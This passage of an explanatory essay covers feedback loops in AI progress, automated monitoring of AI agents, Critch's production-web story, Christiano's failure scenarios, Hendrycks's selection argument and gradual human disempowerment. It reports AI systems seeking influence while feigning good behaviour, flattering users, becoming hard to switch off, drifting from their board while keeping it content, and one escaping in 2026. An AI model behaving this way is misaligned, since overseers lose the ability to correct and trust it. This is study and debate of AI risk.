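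This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure is twofold, each point adds only about 4% and the gain is about 0.3. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the same research effort yields about twice as much progress and the condition falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

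The loop is probably also getting stronger, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median of 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote its June report, gave a 60% probability that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, progress would not necessarily accelerate, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

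### Revenue and computing power

In a second loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and the computing power makes the next AI more capable. This loop can work even if AI contributes nothing to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gains of the two loops add up, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If the research loop had a gain of 0.6 and the revenue loop a gain of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. The revenue loop is slower, because a company can use a better algorithm at once but has to wait for a data centre to be built.

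The loop already operates inside AI companies. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Investors can speed up the loop by providing money years before the revenue they expect arrives. Relying on them also makes the loop fragile, because a loss of confidence would cut spending even if the models were still improving. Local opposition and electricity shortages also limit the loop. In the first three months of 2026, opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

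One of the two loops can also speed up without the other. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and remain much worse at messier work that customers would pay for. Algorithms could then improve quickly for a while without a matching rise in revenue, until a lack of computing power might slow the research.

### When a lead lasts

If these loops favour whoever is ahead, a temporary lead could become permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two economies that compete after AGI arrives. The leader may be ahead in technology quality, AI use and hardware. Each lead tends to fade as the follower copies and invests. But the leads also reinforce one another, since better technology encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology.

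Suppose the leads in technology and in use would each fade at 20% a year on their own. Let a be how much each unit of lead in use adds to the technology lead in a year, and b how much each unit of technology lead adds to the lead in use. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows only if

a × b > 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, their product is 0.03 and the follower catches up. If b is 0.5 instead, the product is 0.05 and the lead lasts, although it would take about 29 years to double. If a and b are both 0.5, the lead doubles in a little over two years.

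When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use AI as widely as it would like, which at first helps the follower. But the leader also has more income to spend on chips and power stations. If it reinvests enough, the shortage starts to protect its lead, because the follower cannot afford to build as fast. Self-improvement would have an even stronger effect, because a technology lead that grows by itself instead of fading would put the leader further and further ahead, even when the other links are weak.

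About 80% of Sytsma's simulations ended with a growing gap between the leader and the follower. Among those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, 96% included self-improvement. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead grows or fades evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the simulations assumed that the lead would reinforce itself. The model also leaves out alliances and political responses, and assumes that everyone can control their AI.

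Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader, such as restrictions on advanced chips, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 6% of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better. This gives rivals a reason to act before they know whether a lead will last, which adds to the pressure to race, even though much of that haste gains them nothing if leads fade.

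### Less time to correct mistakes

Task length now doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow about 64-fold during the two-year legislative delay in the earlier example, compared with about 11-fold at its old pace. If the loop accelerates, a delay of the same length does more harm with each round. In the second row of the earlier table, the first doubling takes a year, but the fifth takes less than six months. By then, a reviewer who took six months to assess a system's safety would be reporting on one that the developer had already surpassed.

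Human review slows the loop but also helps correct it, so a developer that wants to move faster has a reason to automate the review. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before it took effect. According to Raj, the system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. No human team could check so much work so quickly, so automation can strengthen correction as well as weaken it. But Claude also reviews Anthropic's code, much of which Claude wrote, and a flaw shared by the writer and the reviewer could go unnoticed. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

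Faster progress also means that a developer falls further behind when it pauses. A developer that pauses for two weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, falls about 8% behind a rival whose abilities double every four months. If the rival's abilities doubled every month, the developer would fall about 27% behind and lose some of the revenue it needed to buy the computing power to catch up.

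## Processes that no single agent drives

When pausing would make a developer fall behind but wouldn't stop its rivals, people can come to feel that the technology is advancing by itself. Philosophers made that claim long before AI companies existed. Its strongest form is hard to defend, but competition among companies and states can keep technology advancing in much the same way, even if it has no will of its own.

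### Technology as an independent force

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique" had become autonomous. By technique he meant every method that people work out rationally and adopt for its efficiency, including propaganda and factory organisation as well as machines. Once measurement shows that one method is more efficient than another, Ellul argued, people no longer really choose between them. Techniques also combine, so that an advance in one field makes others possible elsewhere, and technique grows without anyone directing the whole. He thought a civilisation could not reverse this growth. But he was describing a tendency of whole societies, not a law of nature, and he wrote in a foreword to the American edition that a general war, an act of God or a wide enough awareness of the threat might change its course.

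In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined why the idea of technology out of control keeps returning in political thought, and what truth it contains. He argued that large technical systems work only under certain conditions, and that people rearrange their surroundings to provide them. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel stations and a steady supply of oil. People also adjust their aims to suit the means they already have, as when a school teaches only what a standardized test can measure. Winner called this "reverse adaptation". He suggested that people disconnect from a system for a while to find out how much they depend on it.

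Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology follows its own logic and determines social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. Neither form explains why a society that dislikes a technology can't refuse it.

### Competition as the mechanism

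In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Groups are free to refuse a useful weapon or a cheaper way of making things, but those that refuse tend to lose wars or markets. Competitors conquer them, buy them out or frighten them into adopting the technology. Over time, nearly all the surviving groups use it. The outcome looks inevitable even though people chose the technology at every step.

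How inevitable technological change looks depends on the scale at which it is studied. A historian of one laboratory will find quarrels, accidents and designs that might have turned out differently, while one who compares continents over several centuries will find similar technologies spreading almost everywhere. Dafoe argued that both accounts can be right.

His mechanism also implies that refusing a technology is easier where competition is weak. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and they were able to keep the restrictions for two hundred years because the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan was building a conscript army with modern weapons.

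Many historians of technology object to determinism even in this form. Alex Roland, in *War and Technology* (2016), compared a new technology to an open door. In Jedlička's summary, people decide first whether to open the door by inventing something and then whether to go through it by using the invention. Those who want to go through may also pay others to open it, as governments do when they fund military research.

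Roland and Dafoe disagree less than they seem to. Roland is right that somebody has to decide to adopt a technology, and Dafoe explains why so many people make the same decision. They differ on how much people lose by not adopting it, which varies from one technology to another. Beliefs matter too. As with talk of an arms race, governments that expect their rivals to adopt a technology may all adopt it, even if none would have done so alone, and a false belief in technological determinism then becomes self-fulfilling.

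### Robust agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to AI. A RAAP is a process that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

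A robust process usually has a control loop that returns it to its course. Among the friends, the loop is each person's wish to stay with the others. In an economy, it may be competition, which rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, whoever they are. This is correcting feedback in the technical sense, but the course it maintains may lead to ever more automation. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent with wishes. He also thinks some RAAPs are good, such as the routines that keep accident rates low in well-run hazardous organisations even when the staff change.

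Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give a small example in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks from AI. In their story, employers use an algorithm to predict which applicants the police will arrest within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, and some start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed. The arrests then make its predictions look correct, and replacing one employer or police officer would do almost nothing to stop the cycle.

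### The production web

Critch's main example is a story about human extinction. Software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's cash flow and staff relations and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

The most automated firms make deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and highly flexible factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One firm develops an engineering assistant, which also improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of the web's workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

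Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. The firms switch to digital currencies because they find banks too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

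Critch then tells the story again with the roles swapped.

| | Management first | Engineering first |
|---|---|---|
| **First product** | An assistant that directs a firm's staff | An assistant that writes code from plain instructions |
| **First jobs to go** | Managers, including some chief executives | Engineers, including some chief technology officers |
| **Later product** | An assistant that does engineering | An assistant that decides what to build and instructs the coding software |
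| **Outcome** | A closed production web, then extinction | The same |

In another version with the same ending, banks survive by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the automated firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

The swap is meant to show that the pressure to produce faster causes the replacement of human workers, not any particular product, profession or company. If so, people could foresee that replacement without knowing who will be replaced first, and if one company were stopped, another would take over its part.

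But writing two stories with the same ending does not prove that the ending is robust. Better evidence would come from cases in which a real participant dropped out. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit Critch's description, since its rivals kept releasing products and OpenAI soon rejoined them. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, too short to show what a long absence would do.

The story also assumes that firms always make the most efficient change available. A reader objected in a review of Critch's post that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Mowshowitz made the same point about slack. This objection bears more on how fast a production web could form than on whether it could form, because slightly stronger pressure over more years might have the same effect.

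*TASRA* also describes how automation reinforces itself. Firms automate to work faster, and fast firms prefer to deal with other fast firms, so each firm that automates gives its trading partners another reason to automate. Critch and Russell compare the resulting dependence to that of acacia ants, which lose the ability to digest other food and end up guarding the trees they live on.

### Two related accounts

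Alexander had described a similar economy in "Ascended Economy?" (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its shareholders are saving for retirement and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms, each time to increase profit. Eventually its lenders are automated banks, and its batteries power lorries that carry materials between automated factories. Output still grows, but no person benefits from it. This is an extreme case of what he had called Moloch, in which competitors give up everything except what helps them compete. Critch adds the claim that it doesn't matter who takes which step.

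Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, described two slower kinds of disaster in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). In one, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. It lowers reported crime without preventing crime, and raises reported satisfaction without making life better. People notice that something is wrong, but their reforms also aim at measurable targets, and they slowly lose the ability to influence where society is heading.

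In the other scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because they behave well to gain it and training rewards good behavior. These systems cooperate until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster weakens society, and then many of them fail people at the same time. Society can't recover because it relies on them everywhere.

Both of Christiano's disasters come from AI systems that don't do what their users really want. In Critch's story, each system may serve its owner fairly well, and the harm comes from competition among the owners. A perfect method for making AI follow its owner's wishes would prevent Christiano's disasters, but Critch thinks it might not prevent the one he describes.

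### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition among firms also determines which AI systems spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this will make the most influential systems selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ.
- **Inheritance:** later members tend to resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this "retention".
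- **Differential survival:** some kinds spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software. They also don't determine which traits will become common. To predict that, Hendrycks needs the further premise that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind, often at the expense of others.

Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it may earn more. If it starts as 10% of all agents, and each of its agents is copied 1.2 times as often as a law-abiding one, it will make up half of all agents after about 12 generations, even if nobody wants a population of lawbreaking agents. AI generations can be very short, so Hendrycks expects such changes to happen much faster than in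 biology.

**Variation** is the easiest condition to grant. Users already adapt agents to different jobs, though many agents run on the same few models, which limits how much they differ. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that a developer who changes an agent can predict some of the effects and avoid the bad ones, whereas mutations in nature arise without foresight.

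**Inheritance** also holds if any resemblance between generations counts, since developers copy models and reuse training data. But they also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixes the lines of descent and so weakens natural selection. Developers can also break inheritance on purpose. In the example above, the lawbreaking kind grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation relative to its rival. Finding and retraining one in six of those agents each generation would cancel that advantage (1.2 × 5/6 = 1), and retraining more than that would make the kind die out.

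**Differential survival** is certain, but what survives depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and have made them friendlier than wolves. Intense competition among breeders doesn't produce aggressive dogs if buyers want gentle ones. One of Hendrycks's own examples, the browser Chrome displacing Internet Explorer, supports their reply, since this happened largely because users found Chrome better.

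Domestication is only a partial answer, because breeders can select only for traits they notice and care about. Some flat-faced dogs can hardly breathe because buyers liked how they looked. Hendrycks points out that an AI system can spread by seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear, or by becoming so embedded in a company's work that switching it off is inconvenient. Both traits could spread even if people still chose every system themselves.

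The premise about **selfishness** is the weakest, partly because Hendrycks defines the word broadly. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish even if it has no concept of people. A combine harvester would also be selfish by this definition, since it replaces farm workers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable ones. Systems that are selfish in this broad sense will plausibly spread, but this doesn't imply that they will deceive people or resist being switched off.

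Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems that learned for themselves later prevailed because they performed better and could do more, although people understood them less. This is good evidence that buyers and developers will give up a safety property for performance, but not that they will favour systems that work against them.

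Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they reproduce and compete without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a paper in which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. They argue that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

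In an ecosystem, attempts at control can select for systems that are hard to control. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated. An AI system that escapes, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would also have to obtain computing power, copy itself and pass on variations over many generations to become part of such an ecosystem.

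The production web suggests a more gradual shift from breeding to an ecosystem, one that doesn't require any system to escape. If an automated company chooses its own software, and its automated customers decide which companies survive, people are no longer the breeders. Hendrycks's argument therefore becomes stronger as people delegate more of these choices.

### Would obedient AI squeeze out its owners?

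Christiano objected to the production web scenario in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate, trade quickly and produce as efficiently as any other, but would use the proceeds for the shareholders. He saw no reason for it to pursue production for its own sake. If food or oxygen ran short, a loyal AI chief executive would secure some for the owners, and it would have warned the board long before the shortage. In his view, Critch's machines let their owners die because the machines are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

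Christiano also thought that caring for people would barely weaken a company's competitive position. If most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one owner reinvests only 95%, he estimated, the owner's share will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The fall is only about a third if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, and in both cases the owner ends up thousands of times richer.

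Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree on a limit, and competition law may forbid such an agreement. Small losses also compound, so if each step preserves 99.99% of what the owners wanted, almost nothing remains after a million steps.

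Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. Some of the dispute is therefore about what "misalignment" means, but he and Critch also disagree about how much a company slows down by consulting its owners. Suppose automated companies double in size every year. If consultation reduces a company's growth rate by 1%, it will be about 7% smaller than its rivals after ten years. If consultation halves the growth rate, the company will be only 3% of their size. Christiano's objection is convincing in the first case, and Critch's reply in the second. Nobody knows the real figure, which probably depends on how well AI systems can explain their plans. The wider dispute about obedient AI also concerns people who own no shares in these companies.

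### Changing the agents or changing the pressure

Critch considers two descriptions of his story equally true. In one, many agents together destroyed humanity, and in the other, competitive pressure did. He compares them to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. They suggest different remedies, and he thinks both are probably necessary. One is to give every AI system and company a strong aversion to pushing people aside. The other is to reduce the pressure to produce and find ways for competitors to cooperate.

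Another of his stories shows the difference. Two countries each build a system to detect an attack and promise to annihilate any attacker. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies, both in the version where machines retaliate automatically and in the version where officials retaliate because those are their public orders. Better sensors would make a false alarm less likely, but one could still be fatal as long as both countries rely on the threat of annihilation. An agreement to scale back the threats would reduce the harm from any remaining errors.

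Measures aimed at agents are easier to start, because a developer can retrain its own model without asking anyone. They work well when a few agents cause most of the harm, or when the trait they remove gives no advantage. If the trait does help, competitors that keep it will gain ground, as the lawbreaking agents did. In that case, a measure that changes the pressure can achieve more. For example, the frequent auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed would remove most of the reward for speed without making any trader less greedy. Critch similarly suggests that persuading all the friends on their way to dinner to give up on the restaurant may be easier than persuading one of them to leave the group.

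Reducing competitive pressure could reduce the benefits of competition, such as lower prices and better products. Critch admits that nobody has worked out what level of competition would be tolerable in a given industry. A regulator would need to see how companies' systems interact, which separate audits of each company might miss. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell suggest requiring companies to report large uses of computing power, much as they already report their use of money and controlled substances. They also warn that local rules, such as the European and Californian privacy laws, may only change where harmful algorithms operate. To reduce the pressure, a rule has to cover most competitors, including those that would gain most by staying outside it.

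## Gradual disempowerment through the economy and the state

In Critch's story, the automated firms eventually need nothing from people. Long before that point, companies and governments might need people less than they do now, and so have less reason to look after them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this alone could end in catastrophe, even if no AI system plots against people. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI takes over the work and decisions that these systems used to need them for. They circulated the argument in January 2025 and presented a shorter version that summer at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

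### The six claims

The argument consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems useful to people. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't function without human work and thought.
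3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one can mean losing influence over the rest. Money buys political influence, for instance, and political influence can bring in more money.
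6. If this continues across several systems at once, people will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The fifth claim describes reinforcing feedback, and the conclusion depends on how strong that feedback is. If it is weak, people might lose some influence and then lose no more. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson also asks why the systems wouldn't reinforce one another in a good direction, since they start out serving people fairly well. People who have votes, money and legal rights can use them to defend all three.

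The second claim is central because it concerns a protection people seldom notice. A government needs officials to carry out its orders and taxpayers to fund it, as well as voters to elect it. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders refused and the coup collapsed. The plotters failed because they needed other people to obey them, not because an election or a court stopped them. Obedient machines would have removed that obstacle.

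Nobody knows how much this protection contributes, because no modern society has done without human work. Governments already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for their pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The treatment of pensioners is good evidence that votes and sympathy can protect people who don't work, at least while most other adults do.

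### Why employers would replace people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers receive about 60% of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures as their baseline. The figures help explain why companies give so much attention to ordinary people, who buy most of what the economy produces and pay for it largely out of wages.

Four pressures could push employers to replace people with AI even if many would rather not. One is competition, as in Critch's story. Another is that AI is easier to scale up. A company that wants twice as many accountants has to find and train them, but it can copy a program as soon as it has enough chips.

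Gaps in regulation add to the pressure to replace people with AI, because governments wrote most employment law and many taxes for human workers. Suppose a clerk's salary is $50,000, payroll taxes add $8,000, and an AI system does the same work for $55,000. The clerk is cheaper before tax, but the employer saves $3,000 by choosing the AI and does not have to give it holidays or sick pay.

The fourth pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI is able to do the work. Suppose a training course costs $60,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises a graduate's pay by $6,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, the graduate gains $180,000, so the course is worth taking. A student who expects AI to take over the job in eight years expects to gain only $48,000, less than the course costs, and doesn't enroll. If many students do the same, and colleges and employers cut training for the same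 reason, skilled workers will become scarcer, which gives employers another reason to buy AI. But if AI arrives later than expected, the shortage will raise the pay of those who did train, and more students will sign up, which counteracts the loop.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Automation doesn't always lower wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks of varying complexity, and assumes that machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. When machines take over a task, production becomes cheaper, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But workers also have to crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment helps workers, because a larger stock of machines makes their labour relatively scarce.

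With the values Korinek and Suh chose and the workforce fixed at 1, output is

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²),

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do and K is the stock of machines. The wage is what a little more labour would add to output. This formula holds until machines are able to do so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce. After that, a worker earns only what the equivalent machine would earn. The table gives the wage for two stocks of machines, with the starting wage set at 100.

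| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting stock of machines | Wage with twice as many machines |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

The second column of wages shows that wages rise at first as automation increases, then fall sharply, with most of the fall coming before machines can do everything. Output grows throughout. With twice as many machines and full automation, output is about 2.4 times its starting level, although wages have fallen by almost two-thirds.

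Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this contest between automation and investment. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines get there in five years, wages collapse after about three. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep growing and output grows about 2% a year. In the fourth version, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain hard to automate, and wages start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

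The model doesn't predict which of these will happen, because Korinek and Suh set the speed of automation themselves. They took the figures of five and 20 years from an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They also find that a shortage of something people can't make more of, such as land or minerals, could eventually lower wages even in the slow scenario.

What economic historians call Engels' pause is a milder precedent. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses this period to warn that new jobs may come too late for a whole generation. Wages did rise later, but factories still needed people to run the machines. If AI could also do the new jobs, workers might never regain their bargaining power.

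### A smaller share or no livelihood

Falling wages don't necessarily make people poor. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household owns all the machines and supplies all the labour, so its total income rises even as its wage collapses. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish two outcomes.

In relative disempowerment, people live well but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people spend 70 out of a total of 100 today, and 210 out of 10,000 in an AI economy. They could buy three times as much, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to about 2%, and few companies would design anything with them in mind.

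In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to it if people and machines compete for the same resources. A household whose income triples will still be worse off if automated companies bid up the price of land, water and electricity tenfold. Whether this happens depends partly on how scarce those resources are and partly on whether governments reserve some for people.

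Some people don't regard relative disempowerment as a catastrophe. A comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humanity to the eighteenth-century European aristocracy. The aristocrats might have preserved their power for a few more decades by resisting the industrial revolution, but they acted as individuals rather than as a class with a single interest. The commenter finds a peaceful loss of human power much less troubling if AI systems deserve a say in the future, as children do. This moral judgement is far less attractive if the loss becomes absolute.

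### What payroll records show

The best current data on AI and jobs come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed between 3.5 and 5 million of those workers a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. AI has therefore not caused visible mass unemployment.

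Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

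The payroll data match the first stage of a forecast that Drago and Laine (2025) made in April of that year in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expected "pyramid replacement", in which large companies first stop hiring at the bottom, because that is easier than firing people, and then lay off one level after another until at most the top executives remain. Hiring of young people had already slowed when they wrote, however, and there is no sign yet of the later stages. They also listed obstacles that could slow the process, such as regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers.

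Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not proved what caused the pattern they describe. Some of the exposed and less exposed jobs were diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each job requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which contain few small firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so AI is unlikely to explain all of these effects. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms.

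Employment can also fall relative to other groups without a rise in unemployment. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take a job in a shop or stay at university, and would not count as unemployed in either case. Irwin and colleagues mistakenly cite an earlier estimate of this relative fall, from the same research, as a 16% rise in unemployment.

Even with perfect employment data, no one could yet tell a good future from a bad one. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first in both the slow scenario, where they never collapse, and the 20-year scenario, where they eventually do. Labour's share of income would give an earlier warning. With twice as many machines and 80% of tasks automated, the wage in the table is still 19% above its starting level, but labour's share has already fallen from 66% to about 37%. Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity.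 Fortune reports that models by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, give far lower gains than Brynjolfsson expects. Payroll records also can't show whether governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need, so the evidence on that comes from political history.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and rights

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers widened their subjects' rights largely because they needed soldiers and money for war. A king who wanted a new tax had to bargain with the people who could refuse to pay it. Mass armies later gave poorer people bargaining power too. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women over 30, in 1918, after more than three years of total war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

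People gain bargaining power from a ruler's needs only if they can refuse to meet them. Tilly himself described how Russia's rulers raised huge armies without bargaining with the serfs, by tightening the landlords' hold over them. Rights also spread for reasons other than rulers' needs. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, after a long campaign and mass petitions. Tilly's history therefore makes it plausible that people would lose some protection if rulers stopped needing them, but it doesn't show that they would lose all of it.

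AI could reduce several of these needs at once. Machines could guard borders and process benefit claims, and AI companies could replace workers as the main source of tax. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income to less than 10% when it receives 90%.

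The losses in the economy and in politics could then reinforce each other. As wages shrink, the government relies more on a few AI companies for revenue, the companies gain more influence over the law, and laws that favour automation shrink wages further. Kulveit and colleagues add culture as a third part of this loop.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from rents, such as payments for oil, that most of their citizens do nothing to produce. Political scientists call these rentier states. Drago and Laine base their idea of an "intelligence curse" on them. They argue that once AI does the work, powerful people and organisations will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as rulers of resource-rich countries neglect their citizens today. They argue that this is not inevitable.

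Some statistical evidence supports the comparison. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say in government. He also suggested that it pays for stronger security forces. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also affect democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian.

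Living standards also differ greatly among rentier states. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens receive free health care and many have government jobs, but they can't vote their rulers out. They are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Their rulers evidently have reasons to spend money on people whose taxes they don't need, including the fear of revolt. Cheap and reliable machines for surveillance and policing might reduce that fear.

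Norway is the best-known counterexample. When it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, all adults had had the vote for more than fifty years, and its courts and tax offices were capable of handling the money. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund and still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana is a more surprising case, because prospectors found its diamonds soon after independence in 1966, yet it has held regular elections ever since. These cases suggest that sudden wealth does less political damage where rulers already have to answer to the public. Most of the leading AI companies are in a country with long-established elections and courts, which is a reason for optimism.

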